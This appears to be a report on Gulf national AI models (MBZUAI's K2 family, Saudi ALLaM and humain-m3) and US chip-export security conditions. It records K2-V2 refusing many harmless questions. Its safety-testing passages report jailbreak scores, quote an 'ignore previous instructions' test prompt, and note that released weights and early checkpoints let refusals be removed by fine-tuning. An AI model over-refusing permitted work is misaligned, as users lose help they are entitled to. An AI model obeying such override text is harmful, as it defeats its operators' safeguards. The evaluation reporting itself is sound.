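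Few outsiders could repeat the whole training process. The batch settings in *K2-V2* imply that it used a cluster of about 3,200 Nvidia H200 chips. If each chip sustained 400 trillion operations a second, pre-training alone would take about a month and a half.

### K2 Think, with and without Alibaba's model

MBZUAI and G42 launched K2 Think, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, in September 2025. Their press release, *MBZUAI and G42 Launch K2 Think*, published by AAP, called the model "fully open source" and said this included the training data. But K2 Think started from Qwen2.5-32B, a model by the Chinese company Alibaba. Alibaba had released that model's weights but not its training data, so outsiders could inspect only the data MBZUAI had added.

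Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2025) state openly in *K2-Think* that they built their model on a Chinese one, from Alibaba. They chose it because Alibaba had not tuned it for reasoning, so any improvement would be due to their own methods. They fine-tuned it on a public collection of worked solutions, then used reinforcement learning on nearly 92,000 problems. In the finished system, a second AI model writes a plan for each question, K2 Think writes three answers, and another model compares them in pairs and keeps the best.

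With a planner and a choice of three answers, K2 Think solved 68.0 per cent of 263 contest problems. That put it ahead of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B at 67.2 per cent and DeepSeek V3.1 at 64.4, though well behind GPT-5 at 80.2. The comparison was uneven, because K2 Think's rivals had neither aid. Cheng and colleagues also give its scores without them, which come to 63.6 per cent when weighted in the same way, behind both open rivals. That was still a strong result for a model of its size, but the claim to have beaten much larger models depended on the extra help.

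MBZUAI replaced the Chinese base model with its own in January 2026. K2 Think V2 has 70 billion parameters and is built on K2-V2, which MBZUAI trained from scratch. MBZUAI (2026) called it the first version to be open "from end-to-end", which in effect corrects the earlier press release. The testing firm Artificial Analysis found that K2 Think V2 guessed less often than K2-V2 on factual questions it could not answer. Its hallucination rate was 52 per cent, down from 89 per cent for K2-V2, according to MBZUAI's *K2 Think V2* (2026).

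K2 Horizon was a much bigger advance. Its largest model scored 47 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, 30 points above its predecessor, according to a post by the firm reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *MBZUAI's K2 Horizon 375B Leaps 30 Points and Ships Its Weights Free* (2026). The model is a mixture of experts. Most of its layers contain 192 small blocks, and a router picks eight of them for each token, so each token uses only about 23 billion of the 375 billion parameters. In MBZUAI's comparison with four open-weights models released around the same time, it came first or second on most coding and agent tests but lagged on expert-level science.

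### How much of K2 Think V2 is home-made

MBZUAI describes K2 Think V2 as "fully sovereign". That is true of the weights, which no foreign developer supplied, but foreign models generated much of the text used to train the model to reason.

About 16 per cent of K2-V2's pre-training mixture consists of questions and answers that a small model from the French company Mistral wrote about web pages. For the next phase, MBZUAI collected more than 250 million mathematics problems and had Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B solve them and write out their reasoning. It added an Nvidia collection with solutions by China's DeepSeek-R1. Two Qwen models also wrote demonstrations of over a hundred styles of thinking, such as a detective's inference from clues. For K2 Think V2, MBZUAI took further science questions from Nvidia's data.

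MBZUAI says it used "only IFM-curated data", and it did select all this material. It also depends less on foreign models than before, because Alibaba cannot take back text that its models have already written, and MBZUAI could use another company's models next time. But the institute learned to build a reasoning model partly by copying the reasoning of Chinese and American ones, so "sovereign" overstates its independence.

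MBZUAI trained K2-V2 on American chips, Nvidia H200s. Its description of the cluster covers the processors and cabling but not the location. The cluster was probably outside the UAE, because K2-V2 came out in December 2025, only weeks after the US government approved a large chip sale to G42, and those chips arrived too late to train it. An American cloud company with its own export licence could have supplied H200s inside the country, though. MBZUAI later trained K2 Horizon on the same kind of server.

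American companies also help to deliver the models. The public website for the first K2 Think ran on Cerebras processors, which produced about 2,000 tokens a second, compared with 200 on an ordinary cloud service. Cerebras joined MBZUAI and G42 in announcing the second version. Hugging Face hosts the K2 Horizon files. Because the weights are public, these services would be fairly easy to replace.

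### Safety tests

Cheng and colleagues tested the first K2 Think on public safety benchmarks, using 100 prompts from each. It scored 0.75 out of 1 overall. It did well at refusing plainly harmful requests (0.83) and holding firm through long conversations (0.89). It did less well against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals (0.72), and on cybersecurity and data protection (0.56). On requests for help with cyberattacks, it scored 0.47.

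K2-V2 gave the desired response to 86.41 per cent of 14,700 prompts. Many of its failures were refusals to answer harmless questions. It scored 0.11 on a benchmark of harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python program, because it refused so many of them.

MBZUAI reported that K2 Think V2 had a safety rate of 98.2 per cent on subjects such as violence, hate and crime. The rate for privacy and physical safety was 83 per cent, and MBZUAI labelled the risk there "Critical". The model refused 89.5 per cent of requests to write exploits, which are programs that take advantage of software flaws.

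MBZUAI used different sets of tests for these models, so their total scores do not show a trend. *K2-Horizon* allows a fairer comparison because it evaluates K2-V2 and the largest K2 Horizon model on nearly the same tests, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra as the judge.

| Area (higher is better) | K2-V2 | K2 Horizon 375B |
|---|---|---|
| All chat safety tests | 0.901 | 0.901 |
| Resisting jailbreaks | 0.967 | 0.918 |
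| Cybersecurity and privacy | 0.911 | 0.828 |
| Answering harmless requests | 0.637 | 0.800 |

The newer model is more useful to honest users and easier to misuse. The greater risk of misuse seems more important than the added usefulness, because MBZUAI cannot withdraw the weights. K2 Horizon's smaller versions are also worse at refusing harmful requests, with scores falling from 0.976 for the largest model to 0.873 for the smallest. All these figures are probably too high, as *K2-Horizon* acknowledges, because the testers used a fixed list of prompts, while a real attacker would adapt to the model's answers.

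MBZUAI added tests specific to the UAE. One consists of hostile requests about government bodies, members of the royal family and critical infrastructure, and every refusal counts as a success. Depending on the requests, this test could reward a model for refusing to criticize officials as well as for refusing to help harm them. Another test consists of leading questions about Emirati institutions, and a balanced answer scores higher than a refusal.

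The chat tests measure the finished models as MBZUAI releases them. Anyone who downloads K2 Horizon can try to remove its refusals by fine-tuning. They may not need to, because MBZUAI also publishes checkpoints from early in training, before developers normally teach a model to refuse. A release rule that applied only to the final weights would not cover those checkpoints.

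## Saudi Arabia's ALLaM and humain-m3

Saudi Arabia has published much less than Abu Dhabi. Anyone can download one small ALLaM model with 7 billion parameters. HUMAIN offers the larger ALLaM 34B through a chat app but has not released the weights. Its biggest model, humain-m3, is derived from a Chinese model. HUMAIN announced it on 3 September 2026, the day MBZUAI released K2 Horizon, and promised to publish the weights later.

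### Two ways to train an Arabic model

SDAIA's National Center for AI in Riyadh started ALLaM. *ALLaM* (Bari, Alnumay and colleagues, 2024) describes four models. Three, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, started from Llama 2's weights, which Meta had published. The team trained a second 7-billion-parameter model from scratch.

Starting from Llama 2 saved a lot of computation, because Meta had already trained it on 2 trillion tokens, mostly English. SDAIA trained the two smaller versions of ALLaM on another 1.2 trillion tokens and the largest, with 70 billion parameters, on another 600 billion, so Meta had done about three-quarters of that model's training.

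Llama 2 handled Arabic badly, partly because of its vocabulary, the fixed list of tokens a model uses to split up text. The model often had to break Arabic words into single letters or even bytes. The word for "book", *kitab*, has four letters in Arabic script, so it could take four tokens, while the English word takes one. Using more tokens makes training more expensive and answers slower, and less text fits in the model's context window.

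Bari and colleagues built a second vocabulary from Arabic text and added every token that Llama 2 lacked. But Llama 2 had learned nothing about the new tokens. A model represents each token as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the new ones needed starting values. The team split each new token into *k* pieces using the old vocabulary and averaged the embeddings of those pieces:

e(new) = (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₖ) / k

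A new token for *kitab* would start as the average of the vectors for its four letters. This is a very crude guess at the word's meaning, but the model learned much faster from it than from random numbers.

A model trained further on mainly Arabic text also tends to lose its English. The team tried six mixtures of the two languages, on up to 20 billion tokens each, and settled on 45 per cent Arabic and 55 per cent English. It had only 270 billion tokens of original Arabic, so it machine-translated another 270 billion from English. The translations also helped the model keep its English. Even so, the smaller models got somewhat worse at English as they learned Arabic, while the 70-billion-parameter model improved in both.

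The team trained the from-scratch model on 4 trillion tokens of English, then on 1.2 trillion tokens of mixed Arabic and English. In trials with 1-billion-parameter models, training on both languages from the start had sometimes weakened the English or slowed the learning of both. The from-scratch model's vocabulary already covered Arabic, so the team didn't need to expand it.

The from-scratch model did better than the 7-billion-parameter version built on Llama 2. This is weak evidence for training from scratch, because the model was also trained on more tokens in total, 5.2 trillion against 3.2 trillion. The stronger reason to train from scratch may be legal. Meta's licence still covers models that other developers build on Llama 2, whereas SDAIA could choose its own terms for a model it had trained itself. The from-scratch model is the one SDAIA later made available for download.

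### How well the first ALLaM models did

ALLaM 70B beat the other models in its size class on four of eight Arabic tests and tied for first with Meta's Llama 3 70B on a fifth. Its most convincing result is on ETEC, a set of nearly 1,900 questions from Saudi education exams that the training team could not see. ALLaM scored 78 per cent, compared with 71 for Llama 3 and 31 for the Llama 2 chat model.

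ALLaM's lead over Llama 3 70B on Arabic MMLU, a school and university exam written in Arabic, looks far too large. ALLaM scored 76 per cent and Llama 3 70B only 36. But the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 scored 54 on the same test, and a large model rarely does worse than a small one from the same family. The larger Llama probably gave answers in a format the scoring program could not read. On the download page for the 7-billion-parameter ALLaM, HUMAIN lists a score of 72 for the later Llama 3.3 70B.

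Bari and colleagues also wrote 70 Arabic questions with follow-ups, on subjects from grammar to health, and had three people judge each pair of answers. ALLaM 13B came second to OpenAI's GPT-4 and about level with Command R+, a much larger model from the Canadian company Cohere. These preferences depend on style as well as knowledge, but they are harder to inflate by training on the test.

ALLaM 70B scored 75 per cent on the original English MMLU, compared with 61 for Llama 2, the American model it was built on, and 78 for Llama 3. SDAIA had therefore added Arabic without lowering the model's English score on this test.

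### The version anyone can download

HUMAIN launched in May 2025 and later took over ALLaM. SDAIA still sets AI policy, while HUMAIN builds the data centres and sells the products, according to the unsigned website arabicagenticai.pages.dev. ALLaM's download page on Hugging Face is now under HUMAIN's account, but it lists SDAIA as the model's developer and funder. Some sample code still uses the name of the old ALLaM account.

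The model available there is a "preview" of the version trained from scratch. It can handle 4,096 tokens at a time, or several pages of text, which is very little by 2026 standards. The page recently showed about 11,000 downloads in a month.

In SDAIA's tests, the preview averaged 64.4 per cent across a set of Arabic benchmarks. That beat Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B (60.6) and TII's Falcon 3 7B (41.3), but Qwen2.5-14B, with twice the parameters, scored 71.3. TII's Falcon-H1 Arabic has since overtaken the preview at the same size. The preview is weaker in English, where it averaged 46.9 against 54.7 for Qwen2.5-7B.

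The preview did best on multiple-choice questions from the Saudi school curriculum. It got 91.8 per cent right, almost the same as GPT-4o's 92.0. On the Saudi general aptitude test, which includes algebra and analogies, it scored 44.5 per cent and GPT-4o scored 62.7. SDAIA had probably trained the model on a lot of Saudi school material, which is useful in a national model but does not make it as capable as GPT-4o.

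The ALLaM release is open-weights but not open-source. SDAIA described its methods in detail, but Bari and colleagues said they were still auditing the training data and could not say whether or when they would share it.

### ALLaM 34B and HUMAIN Chat

HUMAIN kept the more capable model, ALLaM 34B, closed. On 25 August 2025 it launched HUMAIN Chat, an Arabic chatbot for phones and the web that runs on this model. The app can search the web, take spoken questions in several dialects and switch between Arabic and English. HUMAIN (2025) announced that the app runs on the company's own machines in Saudi Arabia. This keeps users' data in the country but makes users depend on HUMAIN, as ChatGPT's users depend on OpenAI.

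At the time, developers could not even pay to connect their own software to the model. HUMAIN's *POWERING THE NEXT GENERATION OF AI* listed that service as "Coming soon". A year later, Middle East AI News (2026) still described the ALLaM family as proprietary.

HUMAIN advertised ALLaM 34B as the most advanced Arabic model built in the Arab world and said Cohere had independently verified this on MMLU. The claim leaves out every American and Chinese model. Cohere is a poor choice of independent judge because it has agreed to build Arabic models with HUMAIN.

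In *UI-Level Evaluation of ALLaM 34B* (2025), Omer Nacar, a researcher in Riyadh, tested the model through its public app because he had no access to the weights. He entered 23 prompts five times each, which gave 115 answers. The prompts covered formal Arabic, five dialects, mixtures of Arabic and English, general knowledge, reasoning, writing and safety. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 graded each answer from 1 to 5 for accuracy, fluency, safety, how well it followed the instructions and, where relevant, dialect.

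The model averaged 4.92 for writing and for mixed-language prompts, 4.74 for formal Arabic, 4.64 for reasoning, 4.54 for safety and 4.21 for dialect. The dialect average must be wrong, or Nacar calculated it differently from the rest, because his scores for the individual dialects are all below 4.21. They are about 3.8 for Najdi, Hijazi and Egyptian, 3.3 for Moroccan and 2.73 for Levantine, and their unweighted average is about 3.5.

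ALLaM 34B seems to understand dialects well but seldom answer in them. When Nacar asked in Najdi about the weather in Riyadh, the model often replied with a correct forecast in English. A casual Egyptian greeting often got a stiff self-introduction in formal Arabic. The AI judges still gave full marks for dialect in both Najdi and Egyptian, so Nacar's description of the answers is more informative than the dialect scores.

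The high scores elsewhere are hard to interpret because Nacar gave no other model the same prompts. His margins of error are also too narrow, since five answers to one question provide much less information than answers to five different questions. The safety prompts were mild. In one, he told the model to ignore its previous instructions and write a random secret password, and it refused. Nacar acknowledges that he used few prompts and relied on AI judges.

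A bigger test would still have had to go through the app. HUMAIN can change the model behind the app at any time, and outsiders cannot tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a separate filter. With downloadable weights, a tester can examine the model alone, and others can repeat the test on the same version.

### A Saudi model with a Chinese base

HUMAIN presented humain-m3 at LEAP, a technology conference in Riyadh. It has 428 billion parameters, about twelve times as many as ALLaM 34B. MiniMax, a Shanghai company listed in Hong Kong, had released the base model, MiniMax-M3, three months earlier. It is a mixture of experts, like K2 Horizon, and it uses about 23 billion parameters for each token.

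MiniMax-M3 gave HUMAIN abilities that no ALLaM model had. It takes images and video as well as text, can operate a desktop computer, and accepts up to a million tokens. It handles so much text by picking out the blocks of earlier text most likely to matter and applying attention only to those. MiniMax says that at a million tokens, each new token takes a twentieth of the computation that the previous model needed.

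HUMAIN then needed a version that was better at Arabic, and accounts differ on who made it. 王 (2026), in *大模型出海有新模式！沙特基于MiniMax底座，打造本土阿拉伯语大模型*, an article from the Shanghai district where MiniMax is based, credits HUMAIN's team with adapting the model. HUMAIN's announcement, which GDN Online carried almost in full, instead credits MiniMax, calling the model "commissioned by HUMAIN and delivered by MiniMax". The headline of the original release by HUMAIN (2026) also describes it as developed by MiniMax. HUMAIN's account is more credible, since a company that sells national AI would have liked to take the credit itself.

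The Arabic training used more than a trillion tokens of what HUMAIN calls "Arabic-native content". That total is surprisingly large, since SDAIA had found only 270 billion tokens of original Arabic in 2024 and Jais 2's developers had 624 billion. HUMAIN may have collected more text, but the total could also include repeats. The token count also depends on the model's vocabulary, because a model that splits Arabic words into smaller pieces gets more tokens from the same page.

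In HUMAIN's tests, humain-m3 averaged 89.37 per cent across seven public Arabic benchmarks. 华尔街见闻's *MiniMax M3“入籍”沙特，中国开源模型拿下“国家级大客户* (2026), an analysis on a Chinese financial news site, gives scores of 87.34 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 87.30 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The unmodified MiniMax-M3 scored about 80.3.

The nine-point gain over the base model is more meaningful than the two-point lead over the American models, because the gain compares the model with itself before the Arabic training. The lead is small, and HUMAIN selected the tests. HUMAIN has not published the training text, so outsiders cannot search it for the test questions, as they can with K2-V2's.

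Some press coverage claimed more for humain-m3 than HUMAIN did. Jais preceded the model by three years and ALLaM by two, but Yicai Global's *Saudi Tech Firm Launches World’s First Arabic LLM Built on China’s MiniMax-M3* (2026) called it the world's first large language model designed specifically for Arabic.

### Where the training ran

HUMAIN has not disclosed where MiniMax trained the model, and the amount of computation required does not settle the question. At six operations per active parameter per token, training 23 billion active parameters on a trillion tokens takes about 1.4 × 10²³ operations. A thousand chips, each running at 400 trillion operations a second, could finish in four days, though a mixture of experts usually runs less efficiently than that. SDAIA's 7-billion-parameter model took more operations, about 2.2 × 10²³, because it trained on five times as many tokens.

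MiniMax could have found that much computing power in China, rented it in a third country or used HUMAIN's own machines. The last possibility would matter most to the American government, because a Chinese company's engineers would have been training a model on American chips that HUMAIN holds under a licence with security conditions. HUMAIN has also made commitments about Chinese hardware. Running the finished model in Saudi Arabia is less of a problem, because HUMAIN can do that without giving MiniMax any access to its machines.

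It is unclear whether American officials objected. Al-Monitor's *Saudi Arabia taps China’s MiniMax for Arabic AI model* (2026) described the deal as a sign that the kingdom was deepening its AI ties with China while pursuing large American partnerships. Some people in Washington want to restrict Chinese models, so HUMAIN took a political risk by putting its name on one.

It also had a practical reason to take that risk. In June 2026 an American export-control order forced Anthropic to suspend access to its new Claude Fable 5 only days after releasing it, and service did not resume worldwide until July. The Chinese analysis argues that the episode showed governments how quickly they could lose access to a model they rent. It also cites a finding by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that the number of national AI projects built on open weights more than doubled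 between the end of 2024 and June 2026. Chinese companies make many of the strongest open models, so a government looking for one to build on will often choose a Chinese model.

In *Saudi firm launches LLM based on Chinese AI model* (Liu, 2026), technology analyst Chen Jing said the Saudi side gets infrastructure it can control, upgrade and adapt. That is partly right, because HUMAIN can keep running humain-m3 whatever MiniMax does. But if MiniMax also did the Arabic training, HUMAIN may need to hire it again for the next version.

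### The promised weights and their licence

At launch, researchers and developers could try humain-m3 only on HUMAIN Node, the company's AI model platform. HUMAIN said it would publish the weights after finishing safety training and alignment, with a target of October 2026. In early December there was no sign that it had published them. HUMAIN has not publicly explained the delay, which could have an ordinary technical cause.

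Doing the safety work before the release makes sense, because a trillion tokens of further training may well have weakened the refusals MiniMax built in. But the benefit is limited, because anyone can already download MiniMax-M3. Holding back HUMAIN's version only denies people with bad intentions a model that is better at Arabic.

HUMAIN plans to use the base model's licence, the MiniMax Community License. According to SemiAnalysis' *minimax m3*, non-commercial use is free, but commercial users must prominently display "Built with MiniMax M3". Companies with less than $20 million in annual revenue must also notify MiniMax once, while larger ones need its written permission before starting commercial use.

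These terms are looser than those for MiniMax's previous model, M2.7. The M2.7 license, as recorded by ScanCode LicenseDB, prohibits all commercial use without written permission. On M3's Hugging Face page, several users thanked the company for the change, but one complained that the definition of commercial use was still ambiguous. Read strictly, the rule might apply to a programmer who used M3 to help write a paid app, though other people thought it covered only companies that sell access to the model. NVIDIA's *MiniMax-M3* cautiously lists the model as ready for non-commercial use.

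M3's licence makes large companies ask for permission, so it does not meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source, although Chinese reports call the model open source. The licence is also stricter than the licences of K2 Horizon and Falcon 180B, which let companies of any size build products without asking first.

Most Saudi banks, telecoms companies and industrial groups earn far more than the licence's revenue limit of $20 million a year. If HUMAIN publishes humain-m3 with the licence unchanged, these companies will need permission from MiniMax, in Shanghai, to use a Saudi national model in their business. HUMAIN may have negotiated the right to give that permission itself, or to serve such customers through Node, but it has not published its contract with MiniMax.

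Few small users could run the model themselves anyway. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone take up about 428 gigabytes. One person on MiniMax's page reported running M3 at that precision on eight Nvidia B200 chips. As with Falcon 180B, most small users would depend on shared hosting, and the larger hosting companies would need MiniMax's permission to offer the model.

### One platform, many suppliers

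HUMAIN does not need humain-m3 to succeed. Middle East AI News describes HUMAIN's strategy as a marketplace in which models are interchangeable. A customer such as a bank would keep its data, security and computing with HUMAIN and switch to whichever model was best. HUMAIN would earn money from the computing regardless of who made the model. This is a reasonable plan for a company with ample money and electricity but limited experience in training models, and it would protect customers if a government cut off one supplier.

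The largest model partnership with a published value is with the French company Mistral, which agreed in August 2026 to work with HUMAIN on AI for cybersecurity and voice, and on frontier models that perform well in Arabic. Mistral (2026) valued the collaboration at "hundreds of millions of Euros". Much of the agreement is a statement of intent. The companies "plan" to develop the frontier models and a joint sales strategy, and Mistral will "explore" using HUMAIN's data centres.

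HUMAIN's Canadian partner is Cohere, whose models were among the competitors that SDAIA had earlier tested ALLaM against.

The deals with American companies mostly cover infrastructure and distribution. Elon Musk's xAI is to have a 500-megawatt data centre in the kingdom, and Adobe has signed up as a data centre customer. Nvidia, AMD and Amazon supply chips or cloud services. HUMAIN is also bringing its Arabic models to Microsoft's platforms, which would make them available to companies that already buy software there. None of these deals requires HUMAIN to release its model weights publicly.

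HUMAIN's partnerships are politically at odds, because it needs American chips to run a marketplace of any size and wants to sell a Chinese model there, among other products. If the US government insisted, HUMAIN could withdraw humain-m3 fairly easily and offer customers a French or Canadian model instead, as long as it had not yet published the weights.

### Whether this is an open model programme

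Saudi Arabia has so far published only one small preview model. HUMAIN offered a better ALLaM model through an app instead of publishing it, so "open model programme" is a poor description of the Saudi effort to date.

The best argument for the label is that HUMAIN has publicly committed to releasing humain-m3, which would be larger than any model MBZUAI or TII has published. Arabic developers would get a strong model they could run without sending data to anyone. But MiniMax had already released the base model and chosen its licence, so HUMAIN's contribution would be the Arabic training it paid for.

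HUMAIN mostly uses open models that others release. Open weights let it commission a version of MiniMax-M3 and run it on its own machines. Mistral similarly offers to let the banks and public bodies that the partners hope to serve adapt and own models built on open weights. A bank that pays for such a model has little reason to publish it, and HUMAIN also has little reason to if the model brings customers to its data centres.

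## Security conditions on American chips up to the end of 2025

HUMAIN took a risk by commissioning a model from a Shanghai company, because it had given American officials assurances about China in order to get chips. G42 had given similar assurances almost two years earlier. In November 2025 the US government approved the same number of chips for each company, on conditions that it has not published.

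### The 2023 licence requirement

The United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Sellers could still ship the chips to most other countries, where dealers could send them on to China. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) extended the licence requirement to many of those countries.

The EAR sort countries into lettered groups. Under the new rule, exporters needed a licence to send advanced chips to any country in groups D:1, D:4 or D:5, which list countries that raise various security concerns. Countries also in A:5 or A:6, the groups for closer partners, were exempt. *Commerce Department Strengthens Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Controls*, a summary by the law firm Kelley Drye, explains that the added countries posed a heightened risk of chips being diverted to China and gives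 the UAE as its example. A list of affected countries on the legal news site Mondaq includes all six Gulf monarchies.

American chips in the Gulf can be diverted in two ways. Someone can physically move them, for example by selling servers to a trader who ships them to Shenzhen. Or a Chinese company can rent chips in Abu Dhabi over the internet, train a model on them and download it. Rules on shipping cover only the first, so American officials used licence conditions to limit the second.

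The 2023 rule allowed sales to the Gulf only if BIS approved each one. The Biden administration made these decisions slowly while it worked on a worldwide system, according to *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales For US Projects In UAE* (2025), a Bloomberg report published by NDTV.

### G42's break with Huawei and Microsoft's investment

In late 2023, G42 announced that it was cutting its Chinese ties, weeks after The New York Times reported on them. Its chief executive, Peng Xiao, said the company could not work with both the American and Chinese sides. Huawei had supplied G42 with servers and other data centre equipment, and Fortune (2023) reported that G42 would phase out these purchases.

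G42 later went further by agreeing to remove the Huawei hardware it already had, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft invests $1.5B in UAE-based AI company G42* (2024). The same article cites a Bloomberg report that G42 had reached an understanding with the Commerce Department in 2023 to scale back its presence in China. *The White House explains why it liked Microsoft’s investment* (Lim, 2024) reports that G42 was also giving up its stakes in Chinese companies, including TikTok's parent company, ByteDance.

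Microsoft bought its $1.5 billion minority stake in G42 in April 2024. The Biden administration had held back the investment until G42 made these concessions, according to *New Tech Transfer Between UAE and China* (2025), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington research institute. Tarun Chhabra, a White House technology adviser, said afterwards that Washington welcomed the deal because it replaced Huawei with Microsoft.

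The investment came with an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement which, despite its name, is between Microsoft and G42. Microsoft (2024) announced that the companies had drafted it in close consultation with the American and Emirati governments, and Microsoft (2025) called it a binding framework "between two private companies". It requires both companies to meet or exceed American standards on cybersecurity, physical security, export controls, technology transfer, data protection, responsible AI and customer checks. Microsoft also consulted Republican and Democratic members of Congress and changed the draft in response.

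The companies have outlined the agreement but do not appear to have published its text. If G42 broke it, Microsoft would presumably be the first to know and the first with a right to act. But Microsoft is a shareholder in G42 and its business partner, and would lose money if the relationship collapsed.

G42 got few chips from this at first. Under Biden, it had limited access on the condition that Microsoft controlled the hardware, according to The Decoder, a German AI news site. G42 could sell Microsoft services that ran on the chips but could not operate the machines. Kahn (2025), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang earnings call namechecked Saudi AI company Humain*, reports that both companies complained of slow approvals even after the deal. By the end of Biden's term, Microsoft had licences that let it build up the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100s, a chip that dates from 2020, in the UAE.

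### The end of the country tiers

The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide system of chip controls, on 15 January 2025, in its last week in office. The rule divided countries into three tiers. Close allies could buy American chips without limit, China and Russia could buy none, and most others, including the Gulf states, faced a national cap. Companies could avoid the cap by accepting security commitments. The rule also controlled the weights of some advanced closed models, as the law firm Baker McKenzie notes.

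The AI Diffusion Rule never took full effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration told its enforcement officials not to enforce it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) argued that the rule burdened American companies and insulted dozens of friendly countries by putting them in the second tier.

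Gulf buyers gained less from this than the headlines suggested. They no longer faced a future cap, but under the 2023 requirement their suppliers still needed a licence for every sale, and BIS no longer had a published scheme setting out what buyers must do to get one.

BIS issued three pieces of guidance on the same day. The first concerned Huawei's Ascend AI chips. Fortune (2025) quoted the announcement as saying that using them "anywhere in the world" violated American export controls, but the version on the BIS website warns only of the risks of using them. The second told sellers how to spot diversion. The third warned of the consequences of allowing American chips to be used to train or run Chinese AI models. Reed Smith (2025), a law firm, noted that BIS based this third warning on its existing catch-all controls, which can require a licence because of what the exporter knows about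 the end use. The warning covers the activity that HUMAIN later took up with MiniMax's model, although it is not a general ban.

### The agreements with the UAE and Saudi Arabia

President Trump and the UAE's president announced the US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership in Abu Dhabi on 15 May 2025. Its main project is a 5-gigawatt data centre campus covering ten square miles. G42 will build the campus, and American companies will help to operate it.

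Three official accounts describe the terms. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025) says the UAE will bring its national security regulations closer to America's, prevent the diversion of American technology, and pay for data centres in the United States as large and powerful as those in the UAE. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) adds that the governments will improve customer checks, and that the computing power is reserved for large American cloud companies and approved providers. The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* (2025) refers to "joint commitments" and promises a working group within 30 days. According to Middle East AI News' *US affirms 'ironclad' commitments in UAE AI Agreement*, that group held its first interagency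 meeting on 26 March 2026, more than ten months after the announcement.

None of these accounts gives the number of chips, which came from unnamed officials. KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*, a Reuters report, gave a figure of up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. Bloomberg's sources said a fifth would go to G42 and that the US had earlier planned on only about 100,000 a year for the whole UAE. Some officials thought Washington had got too little in return for the increase, especially on China.

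The Saudi agreement came six months later and is vaguer. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Solidifies Economic and Defense Partnership* (2025) mentions an AI memorandum that gives the kingdom American systems "while protecting U.S. technology from foreign influence". Arab News' *Saudi Arabia and US sign ‘Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership’* reports that the Saudi foreign minister, Prince Faisal bin Farhan, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio signed the partnership on 19 November. The two governments' *Joint Statement* (2025) lists the supply of advanced semiconductors among its subjects and mentions Saudi land and energy, but contains no security terms. It is unclear whether the memorandum and the partnership are the same document.

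### The licences of autumn 2025

BIS first granted licences to American companies. In September, Microsoft received approval for newer GB300 chips equivalent to another 60,400 A100s. In October, Bloomberg reported licences worth several billion dollars for American companies operating in the UAE, including Oracle, and none for G42. Microsoft's licence was probably part of the same group, since both accounts describe the first approvals for the UAE under Trump.

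This order followed the policy that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had described to lawmakers a few weeks after the May trip. He said allies could buy AI chips if approved American operators ran both the data centre and the cloud service connected to it. Some officials had rejected all direct exports to the two state-backed companies, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in TMTPost's *U.S. Reported to Greenlight Exports of Advanced AI Chips to Middle East*.

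On 19 November the administration approved chip exports to G42 and HUMAIN. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* allows each company to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips if it meets "rigorous security and reporting requirements". According to the same statement, BIS was discussing the requirements with both companies and would check that they complied. The parties were therefore probably still working out some of the details.

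The TMTPost article describes the allowance as 35,000 servers, which would mean several times as many chips. The department's own wording, which is better evidence, puts it at 35,000 chips. That figure also fits Just Security's estimate that each approval would fill a 100-megawatt data centre.

Both companies had wanted far more:

| | G42 | HUMAIN |
|---|---|---|
| Approved in November 2025 | up to 35,000 | up to 35,000 |
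| Sought or planned | 100,000 a year | up to 600,000 over three years |
| Approved share | 35 per cent of one year's chips | about 6 per cent of the total |

HUMAIN's share was better than it looks. HUMAIN itself announced the 600,000 figure on the day of the approval, SpaceDaily reported. The National's *US approves export of Nvidia AI chips to UAE and Saudi Arabia* says these chips were for data centres in both Saudi Arabia and the United States, and those for the United States need no export licence. HUMAIN's first order, in May, was for only 18,000 chips. HUMAIN also planned to put 150,000 chips in Riyadh with Amazon, which could apply for its own licences.

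Microsoft's September approval was equivalent to about 7,500 GB300s, since a GB300 does the work of roughly eight A100s in the arithmetic normally used for training. G42 could buy more than four times as many, only weeks after officials had seemed unwilling to let it buy any.

The chips took longer to arrive. HUMAIN's chief executive, Tareq Amin, announced the first shipment in December 2025, according to the Saudi Gazette. The UAE's ambassador to Washington did not confirm a first delivery to the UAE until May 2026.

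### What the conditions require

Because the licences are secret, outsiders have to piece the conditions together from official summaries, company statements and leaks.

| Condition | How it is known | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Customer checks | Published as a principle, without procedures | The data centre's operator, then auditors |
| Limits on remote use from China | Reported as a licence term | The operator and, by inference, BIS |
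| Physical and network security | Published in outline | Outside auditors and both governments |
| Reporting | Published, without contents | BIS |
| No Huawei hardware | Reported for G42, announced by HUMAIN | Not stated |
| Matching investment in the United States | Published for the UAE, with a stricter version reported | By inference, the officials who issue licences |

Before renting out computing power, an operator is supposed to identify the customer and its owners. On the Abu Dhabi campus, an American cloud company will often do this, under rules it already follows elsewhere. Banks have made similar checks for decades and still open accounts for criminals. A check on a computing customer can fail if a Chinese developer sets up a company in a third country with respectable owners on paper, or if a legitimate customer resells its access.

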